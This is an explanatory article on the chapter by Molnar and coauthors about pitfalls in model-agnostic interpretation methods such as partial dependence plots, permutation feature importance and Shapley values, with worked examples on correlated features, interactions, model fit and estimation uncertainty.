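# General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods: the chapter by Molnar and coauthors in the xxAI volume

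## What the chapter is and which methods it examines

A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to past data to predict an outcome, such as a house price or a diagnosis, from a set of input variables, or features. Many of the most accurate models are too complicated for a person to understand by reading them. An analyst can instead vary the inputs, record how the predictions change, and summarize the results in a curve or a score. Researchers call these methods model-agnostic because they need only a model's inputs and outputs, and so work on any predictive model.

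*General pitfalls of model-agnostic interpretation methods for machine learning models* (2022), by Molnar, König and colleagues, is a book chapter about how people draw wrong conclusions from these methods. Its authors think the methods are useful, but that users apply them to bad models, to data that break the methods' assumptions, or to questions they are not suited to. They write mainly for practitioners, and for nearly every pitfall they describe the problem, suggest partial remedies and list open problems for researchers. They do not claim to cover every pitfall.

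The text went through three versions. On 18 July 2020 the nine authors, seven of them in the statistics department of LMU Munich, presented a short paper at an online workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. That paper, *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, left out methods that explain single predictions. An enlarged preprint followed in August 2021 under the present title. Springer published the final chapter in April 2022 in *xxAI*, an open-access volume of revised workshop papers edited by Holzinger, Goebel and colleagues. The chapter added a section on the Rashomon effect (several models predict equally well but rely on different features), a table of the sources of error, and more on explanations of single predictions.

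### Three methods and what they compute

The chapter focuses mainly on three methods. Below, f is the trained model, n is the number of observations (rows of data), and p is the number of features.

A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. The analyst overwrites that feature with a value v in every row, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the predictions:

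PD(v) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f(v, zᵢ)

where zᵢ stands for the other features of row i. A model, a dataset and a list of values go in, and a curve comes out. The same calculation for a single row, without the averaging, gives an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve.

Permutation feature importance (PFI) measures how much worse the model predicts once a feature's values no longer belong to the right rows. The analyst shuffles one column and compares the error after and before:

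PFI = (1/n) · Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(x′ᵢ)) − (1/n) · Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here yᵢ is the true outcome, L is a measure of error such as the squared difference, and x′ᵢ is the row after shuffling. The method takes a model, a dataset with known outcomes and an error measure, and returns one number per feature. The *Model Interpretation* chapter of the online textbook mlr3book credits the idea to Leo Breiman, who introduced it for random forests in 2001, and the model-agnostic form to Fisher, Rudin and Dominici in 2019.

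The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. In machine learning the payoff is one prediction and the players are the features. Let v(S) be the average prediction when the features in a subset S keep the values of the row to be explained and all other features take values from the data. The share of feature j is then

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! · (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

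with the sum running over all subsets S that do not contain j. A model, one row and a background dataset go in. Out come p numbers, which add up to the gap between that row's prediction and the average prediction. SHAP is the best-known implementation.

A toy model illustrates all three. It has two yes/no features, x₁ and x₂, and predicts f = 10·x₁ + 4·x₂ + 6·x₁·x₂. The dataset has one row for each of the four combinations. The predictions are 0 for (0, 0), 10 for (1, 0), 4 for (0, 1) and 20 for (1, 1), with an average of 8.5.

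- **PDP.** The curve for x₁ rises from 2, the average of 0 and 4, to 15, the average of 10 and 20.
- **PFI.** Suppose the model matches the true outcomes exactly, so that its squared error is zero. Shuffling x₁ changes its value in half the rows on average. Each change costs 10² = 100 where x₂ is 0 and 16² = 256 where x₂ is 1, so the expected PFI is 89. The same sum for x₂ gives 29.
- **Shapley value.** In the row (1, 1), x₁ lifts the expected prediction from 8.5 to 15 if it enters before x₂, and from 12 to 20 if it enters after. The average of 6.5 and 8 is 7.25. Feature x₂ receives 4.25, and the two shares add up to 11.5, which is 20 minus 8.5.

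Two features can enter in only two orders, but p features have 2^p subsets, or about a million for 20 features and about a billion for 30. Each subset needs its own average over the data. Analysts therefore usually approximate by drawing m random orderings of the features, recording what each feature adds as it enters, and taking the mean. The variance of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/m, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orderings. Molnar and colleagues point to the same growth in a full functional ANOVA, which splits a model into main effects and interactions of every order. The common solution there is to keep the main effects and a few selected two-way interactions.

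### What kind of answer each method gives

For the same feature of the same toy model, the methods gave a rise of 13, a score of 89 and a share of 7.25. These results differ because the methods describe different things, and none is wrong. The chapter classifies methods by two criteria.

A feature effect is how much, and in which direction, the prediction changes as the feature changes. Feature importance is how much the feature contributes to the model's accuracy or to the spread of its predictions. PDPs and Shapley values describe effects, and PFI describes importance. Methods can also be global, summarising a model over a whole dataset, or local, explaining one prediction. PDPs and PFI are global. Shapley values are local, but analysts often average their absolute values over many rows to rank features globally, a measure called SHAP importance.

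The distinction between the model and the data-generating process, the real mechanism that produced the data, matters more than the previous two because many of the later pitfalls depend on it. The formulas above all contain the model, f, but not the process. A medical researcher who computes a PDP of predicted risk against age therefore learns how the model responds to age. Researchers usually want to know about patients, and drawing conclusions about patients requires a model that fits the process well. Causal conclusions also require further assumptions.

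### Where errors come from

The chapter traces its fourteen pitfalls to three sources.

| Source of error | Pitfalls |
|---|---|
| An unsuitable model | Poor generalisation; needless complexity |
| A limitation inherent in the method | Predictions at unrealistic data points; averages that hide interactions; main effects mixed up with interactions; unreadable output when features are many; computing cost |
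| A method wrongly applied | One method for every question; mistaking zero correlation for independence; misreading conditional versions of a method; ignoring uncertainty; ignoring the Rashomon effect; ignoring multiple comparisons; unjustified causal claims |

Half of the entries are mistakes by the user. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that the line between user mistakes and limitations of the methods is not sharp, because people often misapply a method when they do not know its inherent limitations. The Rashomon effect also fits the last row a little awkwardly. Equally good models that disagree can exist however careful the analyst is, and the user's mistake is to report one of them as if it were the only one.

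Three of the fourteen pitfalls can spoil an analysis before anyone looks at a plot. They are choosing an unsuitable interpretation method, interpreting a poor model, and using a complex model unnecessarily.

### One method for every question

Molnar and colleagues built a dataset with 20 features and a target, all drawn independently from uniform distributions, so no feature could help predict the target. The best possible model for such data ignores the features and always predicts the target's mean. They trained xgboost, a program that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, with default settings on a small sample. The model overfitted, learning chance patterns in the training rows that do not recur in other data.

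They then ranked the features by PFI on fresh test data and by mean absolute SHAP value. PFI was close to zero for all 20 features, but the mean absolute SHAP value was noticeably above zero for the features the trees had split on.

Both answers follow from the formulas. In the test data, every feature is independent of the target and of all other features, so shuffling a column, as PFI does, changes neither the data's distribution nor any model's expected error. The formula for a Shapley value doesn't include the true outcome y, so the value measures how much a feature moves the prediction but not whether it makes the prediction more accurate. The two methods therefore correctly show that the model uses several features even though none of them improves prediction on new data.

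Which answer matters depends on the purpose. A bank that wants to check whether its credit model reacts to an applicant's age should look at SHAP, and a PFI near zero would be false comfort. A clinic deciding whether a blood test is worth its cost should look at PFI on test data. (On the training data PFI would probably have rated the memorised noise as important, so the choice of data matters as well.)

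Even a single method can give different explanations. LIME, a local method, fits a simple model to the predictions around one data point, and its explanation depends on how wide a neighbourhood the user sets. Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the inputs that would have altered the decision, and they depend on whether the user asks for few changes or realistic ones.

The chapter's remedy is to state the goal of the interpretation in detail before starting the analysis, which Molnar and coauthors say often does not happen. This is sensible, but it requires knowing which method serves which goal, and they admit that the work of establishing this is far from done. Nearly every published method comes with a plausible algorithm, but far fewer come with proofs that tie them to a stated goal or guidelines that a practitioner could follow.

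### Explaining a model that predicts badly

If a model fits the data poorly, an accurate explanation of it is still a poor guide to the world. To illustrate this, Molnar and colleagues simulated data from a known rule,

Y = X₁² + X₂ − 5·X₁·X₂ + noise,

with a further feature X₃ that plays no part. According to lecture slides from the Munich group, SLDS LMU's *Pitfalls and Best Practices*, all three features are uniform between −3 and 3. The authors fitted a linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which can follow smooth curves. They compared each model's PDPs with those of the true rule.

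X₁ and X₂ are independent and both average zero, so averaging over either one removes the product term. The true PDP of X₁ is therefore a parabola, X₁², that falls from 9 to 0 and rises back to 9. The true PDP of X₂ is a straight line with slope 1, and that of X₃ is flat.

A linear regression cannot fit a parabola. Because this parabola is symmetric about zero, the best-fitting line for X₁ is flat when there is plenty of data, and an analyst who trusted that plot would wrongly conclude that X₁ does not matter. The poor fit shows up in the model's error but not in the plot. The linear model can capture 3 of the about 235 units of variance in Y that the features could explain, or little more than one percent. In the experiment, its error was high on both training and test data.

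The random forest failed differently, with a low training error, a much higher test error, and jagged PDPs, especially near the ends of each feature's range. The support vector machine had low error on both sets and came closest to the true curves. A gap between training and test error is normal for a random forest even when it predicts well, because its trees nearly memorise their training rows by design, so test error is the figure to compare across models.

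The standard remedy in machine learning is to measure error on data the model has not seen. Analysts should use a held-out test set when data are plentiful and cross-validation, repeated if necessary, when they are scarce. If they also tune the model's settings, they need nested resampling, in which an inner loop chooses the settings and an outer loop measures the error on rows that the inner loop did not use. None of this can establish that a model has found everything there is to find, because the lowest achievable error is unknown in most real problems. A score can therefore be judged good only relative to the other models tried.

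### Needless complexity and Rudin's objection

The chapter calls it a common mistake to explain an opaque model when an interpretable one would have predicted about as well. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, went much further in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, arguing that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use models that are interpretable from the start. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be equivalent to the model and make it redundant, while any other explanation is wrong in places the user cannot identify. She also disputed the claim that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful, structured features. In their 2020 version, Molnar and colleagues described her as strictly opposed to model-agnostic techniques.

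The argument about faithfulness applies more strongly to some methods than to others. LIME builds a small substitute model, which can disagree with the original. A partial dependence plot (PDP) instead correctly averages the original model's predictions, and its weakness is that it leaves out a lot. Even so, Rudin is right in practice that a person who can read the whole model doesn't need a partial summary.

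Molnar and colleagues give milder advice, which is to start with a linear model or a decision tree and move on, if necessary, to a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM predicts with a sum of smooth curves, one per feature, so each curve also serves as that feature's partial dependence plot (PDP). Component-wise boosting, a fitting procedure that adds one small term at a time, lets the analyst raise the complexity gradually and see how much each step improves performance. They recommend a complex model only if its gain in performance is "both significant and relevant", which the practitioner has to judge. They add that even a linear model becomes hard to follow with many features and interactions.

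The chapter's evidence that simple models can compete was already old in 2022. It includes a 2003 comparison of credit-scoring methods, David Hand's 2006 finding that simple classifiers often reach more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones, a 2018 study in which classical statistical methods beat neural networks at forecasting time series, and two medical studies in which logistic regression was competitive. These examples show that complex models do not always perform better, but they are weak evidence of how often simple models match them today.

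The simplest models do worse on newer benchmarks. In *TabArena*, Erickson and colleagues (2025) rated methods for tabular data on the Elo scale, which chess uses to turn wins and losses into a single number. With tuning and ensembling, the boosted-tree program LightGBM scored 1532. The explainable boosting machine, a GAM made of small trees, scored 1292, and linear models scored 919. Under the usual Elo formula, the 240-point gap means that LightGBM beats the explainable boosting machine on about four datasets in five. The differences in error are more informative than the ratings. The best method on each dataset had an average error about 8 percent lower than LightGBM's, 14 percent lower than the explainable boosting machine's and 31 percent lower than the linear models'. The top of the ranking has since changed. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) lists Seldon fourth of 109 entries on the same benchmark,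 behind the newer systems LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular.

Additive models do better when they can also include pairs of features. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested such a model on 300 datasets in *Rethinking GA2Ms*. Without tuning, it ranked 11th of 29 methods for regression and 7th of 32 for classification. These results call for some caution because the model is their own. Its readability is also debatable, since with 20 features it contains 190 pairwise surfaces. More interestingly, they also tested the model on data unlike its training data, by cutting regions out of existing datasets, training on the rest and testing on the missing part. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of the 22 datasets they kept for this comparison. This advantage looks fairly consistent, but its average size is uncertain because two datasets account for more than half of it.

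The advice to start with a simple model also doesn't specify which one. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They included no black boxes, so their study cannot show how much, if at all, choosing an interpretable model reduces predictive performance. The methods ranked in a stable order for regression, with explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression (a search for a short formula) performing best. They found no stable order for classification, and the measurable properties of a dataset did not predict which method would perform best.

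The gap between simple and complex models varies from one dataset to the next, and averages over hundreds of datasets hide this variation. *XNNTab* (2025) gives scores for seven classification datasets on a scale where 1 is perfect. On one of them, logistic regression scores 0.701, against 0.716 for xgboost, and beats a random forest. On another, it scores 0.358, against 0.974 for xgboost and 0.932 for a single decision tree. A practitioner cannot know in advance which of these cases a new dataset resembles, and fitting the simple models first takes little effort.

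## Correlated features and predictions at impossible data points

A low test error shows that a model predicts well for new rows that resemble the observed data. PFI, PDPs and Shapley values also depend on the model's predictions for rows that the analyst creates by combining values from different observed rows. When features depend on each other, many of these combinations could never occur, and test error doesn't show how well the model predicts for them.

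### How shuffling creates impossible rows

Suppose a dataset records each person's age and employment status. To compute the PFI of age, an analyst shuffles the age column, and some retired people receive the ages of children. A PDP creates such cases more systematically, because it sets age to 8 in every row, then to 9, and so on. The usual method of computing Shapley values fills in missing features with values from other rows, which has the same effect. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

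Such rows can make up much of the shuffled data. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, give an example with two standard normal features whose correlation is 0.9. In data like these, the two values differ by more than 1.34 in about 3 rows out of 1,000. Shuffling one column raises that share to about a third.

The model returns a prediction for every impossible row, but training penalises errors only on the training rows, so two models can match on all real data and differ widely elsewhere. Zhu and Apley trained a neural network, boosted trees and a random forest on 10,000 simulated rows, and all three explained about 97 percent of the variance in cross-validation. On new data with independent features, the boosted trees and especially the random forest were much less accurate than the neural network. Molnar and colleagues warn that the problem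 is worse when a model relies on interactions, and that the interpretation methods give impossible rows the same weight as realistic ones.

Unrealistic rows can arise even when the features are independent. Many programs compute effect curves at evenly spaced values between a feature's minimum and maximum. Suppose 99 people earn between 20,000 and 100,000 dollars a year and one earns 10 million. On a grid of 20 values, the second is about 545,000, so 18 of the 20 lie between 100,000 and 10 million, where nobody's income falls. Molnar and colleagues recommend using quantiles or a random sample of the observed values instead. This keeps each value realistic but does not prevent impossible combinations.

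### One model under every method

Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. The outcome Y and the feature X₁ are independent standard normal variables, X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, and the model predicts f = x₁ − x₂. On real data the features cancel, so the model always predicts 0. Its mean squared error is 1, the variance of Y, and no model could do better because neither feature carries information about Y.

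When the analyst shuffles X₁, the error becomes the variance of Y − X̃₁ + X₂, where X̃₁ is the shuffled feature. These three variables are independent and each has variance 1, so the error is 3 and the PFI is 2. X₁ gets a positive score although it is useless for predicting Y.

Ewald and colleagues use the example only for PFI, but the results of the other methods follow from their definitions. One of these methods, conditional feature importance (CFI), is the rise in error when the analyst replaces a feature with values that fit the row's other features. Another, accumulated local effects (ALE), is a curve that adds up the changes in the prediction over many small steps in a feature, using only rows close to each step.

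| Method | Result for X₁ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PFI | 2 | Shuffling separates X₁ from its copy |
| PDP | Line with slope 1 | The average of v − X₂ is v |
| ALE | Line with slope 1 | Each step in x₁ raises the prediction by the size of the step |
| Marginal Shapley value | x₁ | See below |
| CFI | 0 | The only value of X₁ that fits X₂ is the original one |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0 | Either feature reveals the other, so the expected prediction is always 0 |

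The marginal Shapley value draws the missing features independently of the known ones. The expected prediction is then 0 with no feature known, x₁ with only X₁ known, −x₂ with only X₂ known, and 0 with both known. X₁ therefore adds x₁ if it enters first and x₂ if it enters second. Since x₁ = x₂, the Shapley value of X₁ is x₁, and that of X₂ is −x₁. In a row where both features equal 2, the Shapley values are +2 and −2, although the prediction equals the average.

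The nonzero results depend entirely on how the model behaves away from the data. The model 10·(x₁ − x₂) also predicts 0 in every real row, so no amount of test data could distinguish the two models, but its PFI is 200 and its PDP and ALE curve have slope 10. ALE does no better than the PDP here because even a tiny step in x₁ moves off the line x₁ = x₂, where all the data lie.

### Dependence that correlation misses

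Analysts often check for dependence with the Pearson correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two features follow a straight line. Suppose X₁ is standard normal and X₂ = X₁². X₁ determines X₂, but their correlation is zero because the relationship falls on the left as much as it rises on the right. Spearman's rank correlation, which suits relationships that only rise or only fall, is also zero here. An analyst who concluded from these zeros that the features were independent and shuffled X₁ would create impossible rows, such as ones with X₁ near 0 and X₂ near 4.

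Molnar and colleagues advise adding at least one measure that detects non-linear dependence, such as the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For each pair of rows, the analyst computes how similar the rows are in X₁ and in X₂, and HSIC measures whether pairs that are more similar in X₁ also tend to be more similar in X₂. With a suitable similarity function, the true value of HSIC is zero only if the features are independent. In the chapter's example, two highly dependent features have a correlation near zero. A test based on HSIC rejects independence, but a test based on Pearson correlation does not.

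Checking features two at a time can miss dependence that involves three or more of them. Suppose the data contain two independent fair coin flips and a third feature that is 1 exactly when they differ. Every pair of these features is independent, but shuffling any one of them makes about half of the rows impossible. To catch this, the analyst has to test each feature against all the others together. In a large dataset, such a test will also flag dependence too weak to matter, so a significant result is a reason to inspect the shuffled rows but is not enough to discard the method.

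### The case against permuting features

Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch argued against measuring a feature's importance by permuting its values in their 2019 paper *Please Stop Permuting Features*. In the 2021 journal version, written with Zhou, they simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features. When two of the features were strongly correlated, those two tended to rank higher in permutation importance for machine learning models, although their weights had not changed. They recommended drawing replacement values conditionally on the other features, or retraining the model without the information in the feature. Both alternatives require fitting at least one more model, either of the feature or of the outcome.

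One reply is that extrapolation is right when we want to know how the model behaves off the data. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ in the earlier example are two thermometers in the same tank. If one fails, the readings separate and the prediction moves away from 0. A PFI of 2, or of 200 for the steeper model, is then a useful warning, and someone who saw only a CFI of 0 would miss the danger. Zhu and Apley make a similar point about features that moved together in the past but that somebody may control separately in future. This reply justifies only conclusions about the model, so the PFI still doesn't show that the thermometers are informative about Y.

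Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, defend PFI on other grounds. They prove that, for the best possible model and under standard assumptions about noise, PFI is zero exactly when a feature adds no information to the others. The best model ignores such a feature, so shuffling it changes nothing. This contradicts Ewald and colleagues' view that PFI is unsuitable for finding out what a feature adds to the rest. In simulations with 5,000 rows, ten features and a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring features, the PFI of an irrelevant feature was about zero for gradient boosting.

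The proof assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others, which rules out the x₁ − x₂ example, but a slightly changed version satisfies the assumption. If X₂ equals X₁ plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.1, the best model still predicts 0. The model x₁ − x₂ now has an error of 1.01, only one percent above the minimum, but the PFI of X₁ is still 2. The theorem is correct but of limited help in practice, because a fitted model can be very close to the best one in test error and far from it in PFI. Reyero Lobo and colleagues themselves say they know of no fully valid significance test for PFI.

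### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers describe marginal methods as true to the model and conditional methods as true to the data. A marginal method assigns zero to any feature the model does not use, but it requires the model to extrapolate. A conditional method uses realistic rows, but its results mix a feature's effect with the effects of everything related to it.

Zhu and Apley derive formulas that show how large the difference can be. If a correct model predicts f = x₁ and ignores X₂, and both features are standard normal with correlation ρ, then the PFI of X₁ is 2 for any ρ. Its CFI is 2(1 − ρ²), because resampling changes only the part of X₁ that X₂ cannot predict. The squared conditional Shapley value, averaged over the data, is 1 − 3ρ²/4 for X₁ and ρ²/4 for X₂, even though the model does not use X₂.

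| Correlation | PFI of X₁ | CFI of X₁ | Conditional Shapley, X₁ | Conditional Shapley, unused X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

At a correlation of 0.99, conditional Shapley values are nearly the same for the feature that the model uses and the one that it ignores. The weakness of CFI is different. If the model used both features with a weight of 1, each would have a CFI of only 0.04, while an unrelated feature with a weight of 0.3 would score 0.18. A clinic with two nearly identical blood tests could correctly infer from low CFI scores that it can drop either test, but dropping both would be a bad mistake.

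CFI never assigns importance to a feature that the model doesn't use, because resampling that feature leaves every prediction unchanged. Conditional Shapley values can assign importance to such a feature because they resample the other features to fit it. Conditional PDPs have the same problem. The chapter demonstrates the difference with three features and a linear model that uses only X₂ and X₃. PFI identifies both as relevant, while CFI identifies only X₃ because X₂ contributes nothing of its own. A conditional version of SAGE, which applies the Shapley idea to a model's overall performance, identifies all three as relevant, including the unused X₁.

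### Accumulated local effects

Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu designed ALE plots to show how predictions change when only one feature changes, without extrapolating far from the data. The analyst splits the feature's range into intervals with about the same number of rows in each. For every row, they set the feature to the upper and lower ends of its interval, keep the other features fixed, and take the difference between the two predictions. They then average the differences within each interval and add up the averages from left to right to get the curve. No row moves further than the width of its interval. Molnar and colleagues recommend ALE for dependent features, but they note that its plots can be unintuitive even for simple linear models with interactions.

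Zhu and Apley (2025) turn the curve into an importance score by measuring how much it varies over the data. They tested the score on 200 rows with two almost equal features and an outcome of x₁ + x₂² plus noise. The two terms vary by nearly the same amount, so the features should get similar scores. Over 100 repetitions with a neural network, all the methods gave the features roughly similar scores on average, but the scores from PFI and marginal Shapley values varied far more between repetitions. In the worst repetition for each method, the two features scored 0.20 and 0.38 with ALE, 0.20 and 0.93 with PFI, and 0.69 and 0.005 with Shapley values.

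The problem persisted in the simulation with 10,000 rows. X₁ and X₂ should both have outranked X₃, which was strongly correlated with X₂. All methods ranked them that way for the neural network, but for the random forest, PFI ranked X₃ above X₂, and Shapley values ranked it first. A version of the ALE score that includes interactions kept the right order for all three models. It took at most about 3 seconds per feature on a laptop, compared with 12 to 40 minutes for Shapley values. These results are good evidence that ALE limits the damage from extrapolation. They are weaker evidence that it is the best measure of importance, because ALE's inventors ran the simulation and chose a definition of the right answer that matches their method.

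### Conditional sampling

Computing CFI requires realistic replacement values for a feature. The usual method is to predict the feature from all the others, shuffle the prediction errors between rows, and add them back to the predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues found that this can still produce points outside the data. They instead convert each feature to a normal scale according to its ranks, shuffle the errors on that scale, and convert back. They prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if the features are jointly normal after the conversion, a form of dependence called a Gaussian copula.

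They tested this restricted permutation on the simulation designed by Hooker and coauthors, with 2,000 rows, a correlation of 0.9 between X₁ and X₂, and 50 repetitions. By their conditional standard, the correct score for X₁ is 0.167 when the features are independent and 0.033 when they are correlated. With correlated features, plain PFI stayed near 0.167 for a linear model and a neural network, and rose for a random forest. Restricted permutation came close to the correct score for the first two models, but varied more for the random forest.

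Zhu and Apley hold that a feature's importance in an additive model should not depend on its correlation with other features. They would consider 0.167 correct and count only the random forest's result as an error. The disagreement also affects how to judge the two ALE scores that Borgonovo and colleagues propose. One missed their target in both size and ranking. The other scored X₁ and X₂ as if they were independent, which is wrong by the conditional standard but right by the marginal one.

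Their results on the Boston Housing data are harder to dispute. They fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions, which explained about 92 percent of the variance on test data. When they computed PFI by shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots, the squared error rose by about 220, although the variance of house values was only 84. With restricted permutation, it rose by 0.72. SHAP had the same problem as PFI. For one house with a predicted value of 6.0, it attributed 448 to the tax rate, and the calculation included a prediction of about −1,000. A random forest on the same data was much less affected, as expected, since a forest averages outcomes from its training data and cannot predict values outside their range.

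In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, their CFI tends to zero for a feature that adds no information if either the replacement values are right or the model has learned to ignore the feature. The result does not ensure that the scores of useful features are accurate.

Their proof that the usual procedure works also assumes that the prediction errors for each feature are independent of the other features. The example X₂ = X₁² violates this assumption. The best prediction of X₁ from X₂ is always 0, so the errors equal the values of X₁, and shuffling them is the same as ordinary permutation. Working on the normal scale does not help either. An analyst who missed the dependence because the correlation was zero could therefore adopt this remedy and still get the impossible rows.

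### Subgroups and groups of features

A simpler way to keep rows realistic is to shuffle a feature only among similar rows. Molnar and several of his coauthors developed a version that uses a decision tree to split the data into subgroups in which the feature depends less on the other features. Each subgroup then gets its own importance score or effect curve, which describes the model's behaviour on fairly realistic data.

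The success of this approach depends on how fine the subgroups are. In the x₁ − x₂ example, splitting the rows at the median of X₂ and shuffling X₁ within each half reduces the importance of X₁ from 2 to 0.73. With four equal subgroups it falls to 0.28, and it approaches 0 as the subgroups get smaller. But Zhu and Apley point out that with many correlated features, subgroups have to be large to contain enough rows, so considerable extrapolation can remain.

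The analyst can also shuffle related features together, so that each row receives the whole group's values from another row. In the x₁ − x₂ example this gives the pair an importance of 0, which is correct because the two values still cancel. The approach suits features that are strongly related within groups but only weakly related between them. Grouping also makes long lists of features readable. Molnar and colleagues give the example of the PhoneStudy, which used 1,821 features of smartphone behaviour to predict personality. The features were dependent, and their individual effects were small or non-linear. Researchers sorted them into categories such as music consumption and app usage, and scored each category as a whole. For one prediction task, they found that app usage and overall phone usage were sufficient most of the time.

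Group scores explain little when nobody can describe the group in words. They also don't show which features within a group matter or in which direction those features move the prediction. Methods for finding the direction were only beginning to appear when the chapter came out.

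## Averages that hide interactions, and results that rest on one model

PDPs can mislead even when all features are independent, because an average over rows hides opposite effects in different rows. This happens when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Molnar and colleagues illustrate it with data simulated from

Y = 3·X₁ − 6·X₂ + 12·X₂·1(X₃ ≥ 0) + noise,

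where the last term applies only when X₃ is zero or more. All three features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1.

The slope of X₂ is −6 when X₃ is negative and +6 otherwise. Each case covers half the rows, so the slopes cancel and the true PDP of X₂ is flat. The PDP of X₃ is also flat, because moving X₃ from negative to positive adds 12·X₂ to the prediction, which averages to zero. ALE curves are also averages and are just as flat. The PDP of a random forest trained on 1,000 such rows showed almost no influence of X₂.

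Importance scores give a different impression. The table shows the results for a model that matches the rule exactly, using squared error for PFI.

| Feature | PDP | PFI | Mean absolute Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Line with slope 3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| X₂ | Flat | 24 | 1.5 |
| X₃ | Flat | 24 | 1.5 |

The squared difference between two independent draws of a feature averages 2/3. Shuffling X₁ therefore raises the mean squared error by 3² · 2/3 = 6, and shuffling X₂ raises it by 6² · 2/3 = 24. Shuffling X₃ changes its sign in half the rows. In those rows the prediction moves by 12·X₂, and the square of that change averages 48, so the mean squared error over all rows again rises by 24.

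X₂ and X₃, the two features with flat curves, each have four times the PFI of X₁. The three scores add up to 54, but shuffling all three columns together raises the error by only 30. The sum is 24 higher because PFI counts the interaction between X₂ and X₃ once for each feature.

Shapley values give X₂ and X₃ each a share of their interaction. In a row where every feature equals 0.5, the prediction is 4.5 above average and each feature receives 1.5. These values don't show that X₁ acts alone while X₂ and X₃ act only together. SHAP interaction values, an extension by Scott Lundberg and colleagues, separate the two cases by assigning 1.5 to X₁, 3 to X₂ and X₃ as a pair, and nothing to either of them individually.

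### Finding the interaction

Molnar and colleagues recommend plotting ICE curves, one for each row, along with the PDP. In the simulation, half of the ICE curves for X₂ rise and half fall, which shows that the flat average is misleading. The curves also start at different heights because X₁ differs between rows. Centred ICE curves remove these differences by subtracting each curve's value at a common point. If that point is −1, the curves of a perfect model form two lines, one ending at +12 and the other at −12.

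Derivative ICE curves show the slope of each ICE curve, and the spread of the slopes indicates where the interaction is strongest. For the chapter's random forest, the spread was greatest near X₂ = 0. The rule that generated the data has slopes of +6 and −6 at every value of X₂, so the peak comes from the forest rather than from that rule.

None of these plots shows that X₃ is the feature X₂ interacts with. A two-dimensional PDP does, because it varies two features at once and shows the average prediction as a surface. Here the surface rises with X₂ where X₃ is positive and falls where X₃ is negative. But the analyst has to inspect one surface for every pair of features.

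The H-statistic, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu introduced in 2008, reduces each surface to a number. If two features do not interact, their joint partial dependence is the sum of their separate curves. The statistic measures how far it departs from that sum:

H² = Σᵢ [PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ]² / Σᵢ PDⱼₖ²

Each term is evaluated at the feature values of row i, after shifting every function to average zero. For X₂ and X₃, the separate curves are zero, so the numerator equals the denominator and H² is 1, its maximum. For X₁ and X₂, H² is 0.

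Because H² is a ratio, it doesn't show whether an interaction is large enough to matter. Two features that affected the prediction only through a term of 0.01·X₂·X₃ would also score 1. H² also takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 rows, the joint function for one pair requires a million predictions. When features are dependent, H² has the same extrapolation problem as the PDP.

Interactions among three or more features are harder still. Suppose a model with three features predicts +1 when an even number of them are negative and −1 otherwise. If the features are independent and symmetric around zero, every PDP of one or two features is flat. Molnar and colleagues repeat the advice to consider a three-way interaction only when all the two-way interactions within it are significant. This is sensible where interactions weaken as more features are involved, but it would miss the interaction in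 this model. They add that most methods for measuring interactions cannot handle dependent features, and that finding the form of an interaction remains difficult.

### Estimation error and retraining variance

A PDP can also show an effect that does not exist. Molnar and colleagues simulated an outcome equal to the sum of nine features plus noise, added a feature X₁ with no effect, and trained a random forest on 100 rows. They plotted ten PDPs of X₁ for this one forest, each from a different sample of 100 rows, and the curves differed because of estimation error. They then generated ten new datasets and trained a new forest on each, so the curves also varied because the model changed.

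With a perfect model, estimation error would shift the whole PDP up or down without tilting it, and more data would shrink the error. The nine useful features are uniform between 0 and 1, so the standard error of the curve's height would be about 0.09 with 100 rows and 0.009 with 10,000. But if a forest has fitted a chance pattern in X₁, the bend in its PDP comes from the model itself, and averaging over more rows only measures that bend more precisely.

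An auditor who wants to know how a deployed model behaves only has to account for estimation error, and can do so by repeating the calculation with new samples or permutations. A researcher who wants to know how a feature relates to the outcome must also retrain the model on new or resampled data. Confidence intervals that treat the model as fixed are too narrow for the researcher's question, and the existing intervals for permutation feature importance were of this kind when the chapter appeared.

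Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, compared the two sources of error on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. They called a pair unstable if its order in the SHAP ranking reversed in more than 10 percent of comparisons. When they recomputed SHAP 20 times for one neural network with different background samples of 50 rows, 47 pairs were unstable. With 200 background rows, 18 were. Across 20 retrained networks, 380 pairs were unstable.

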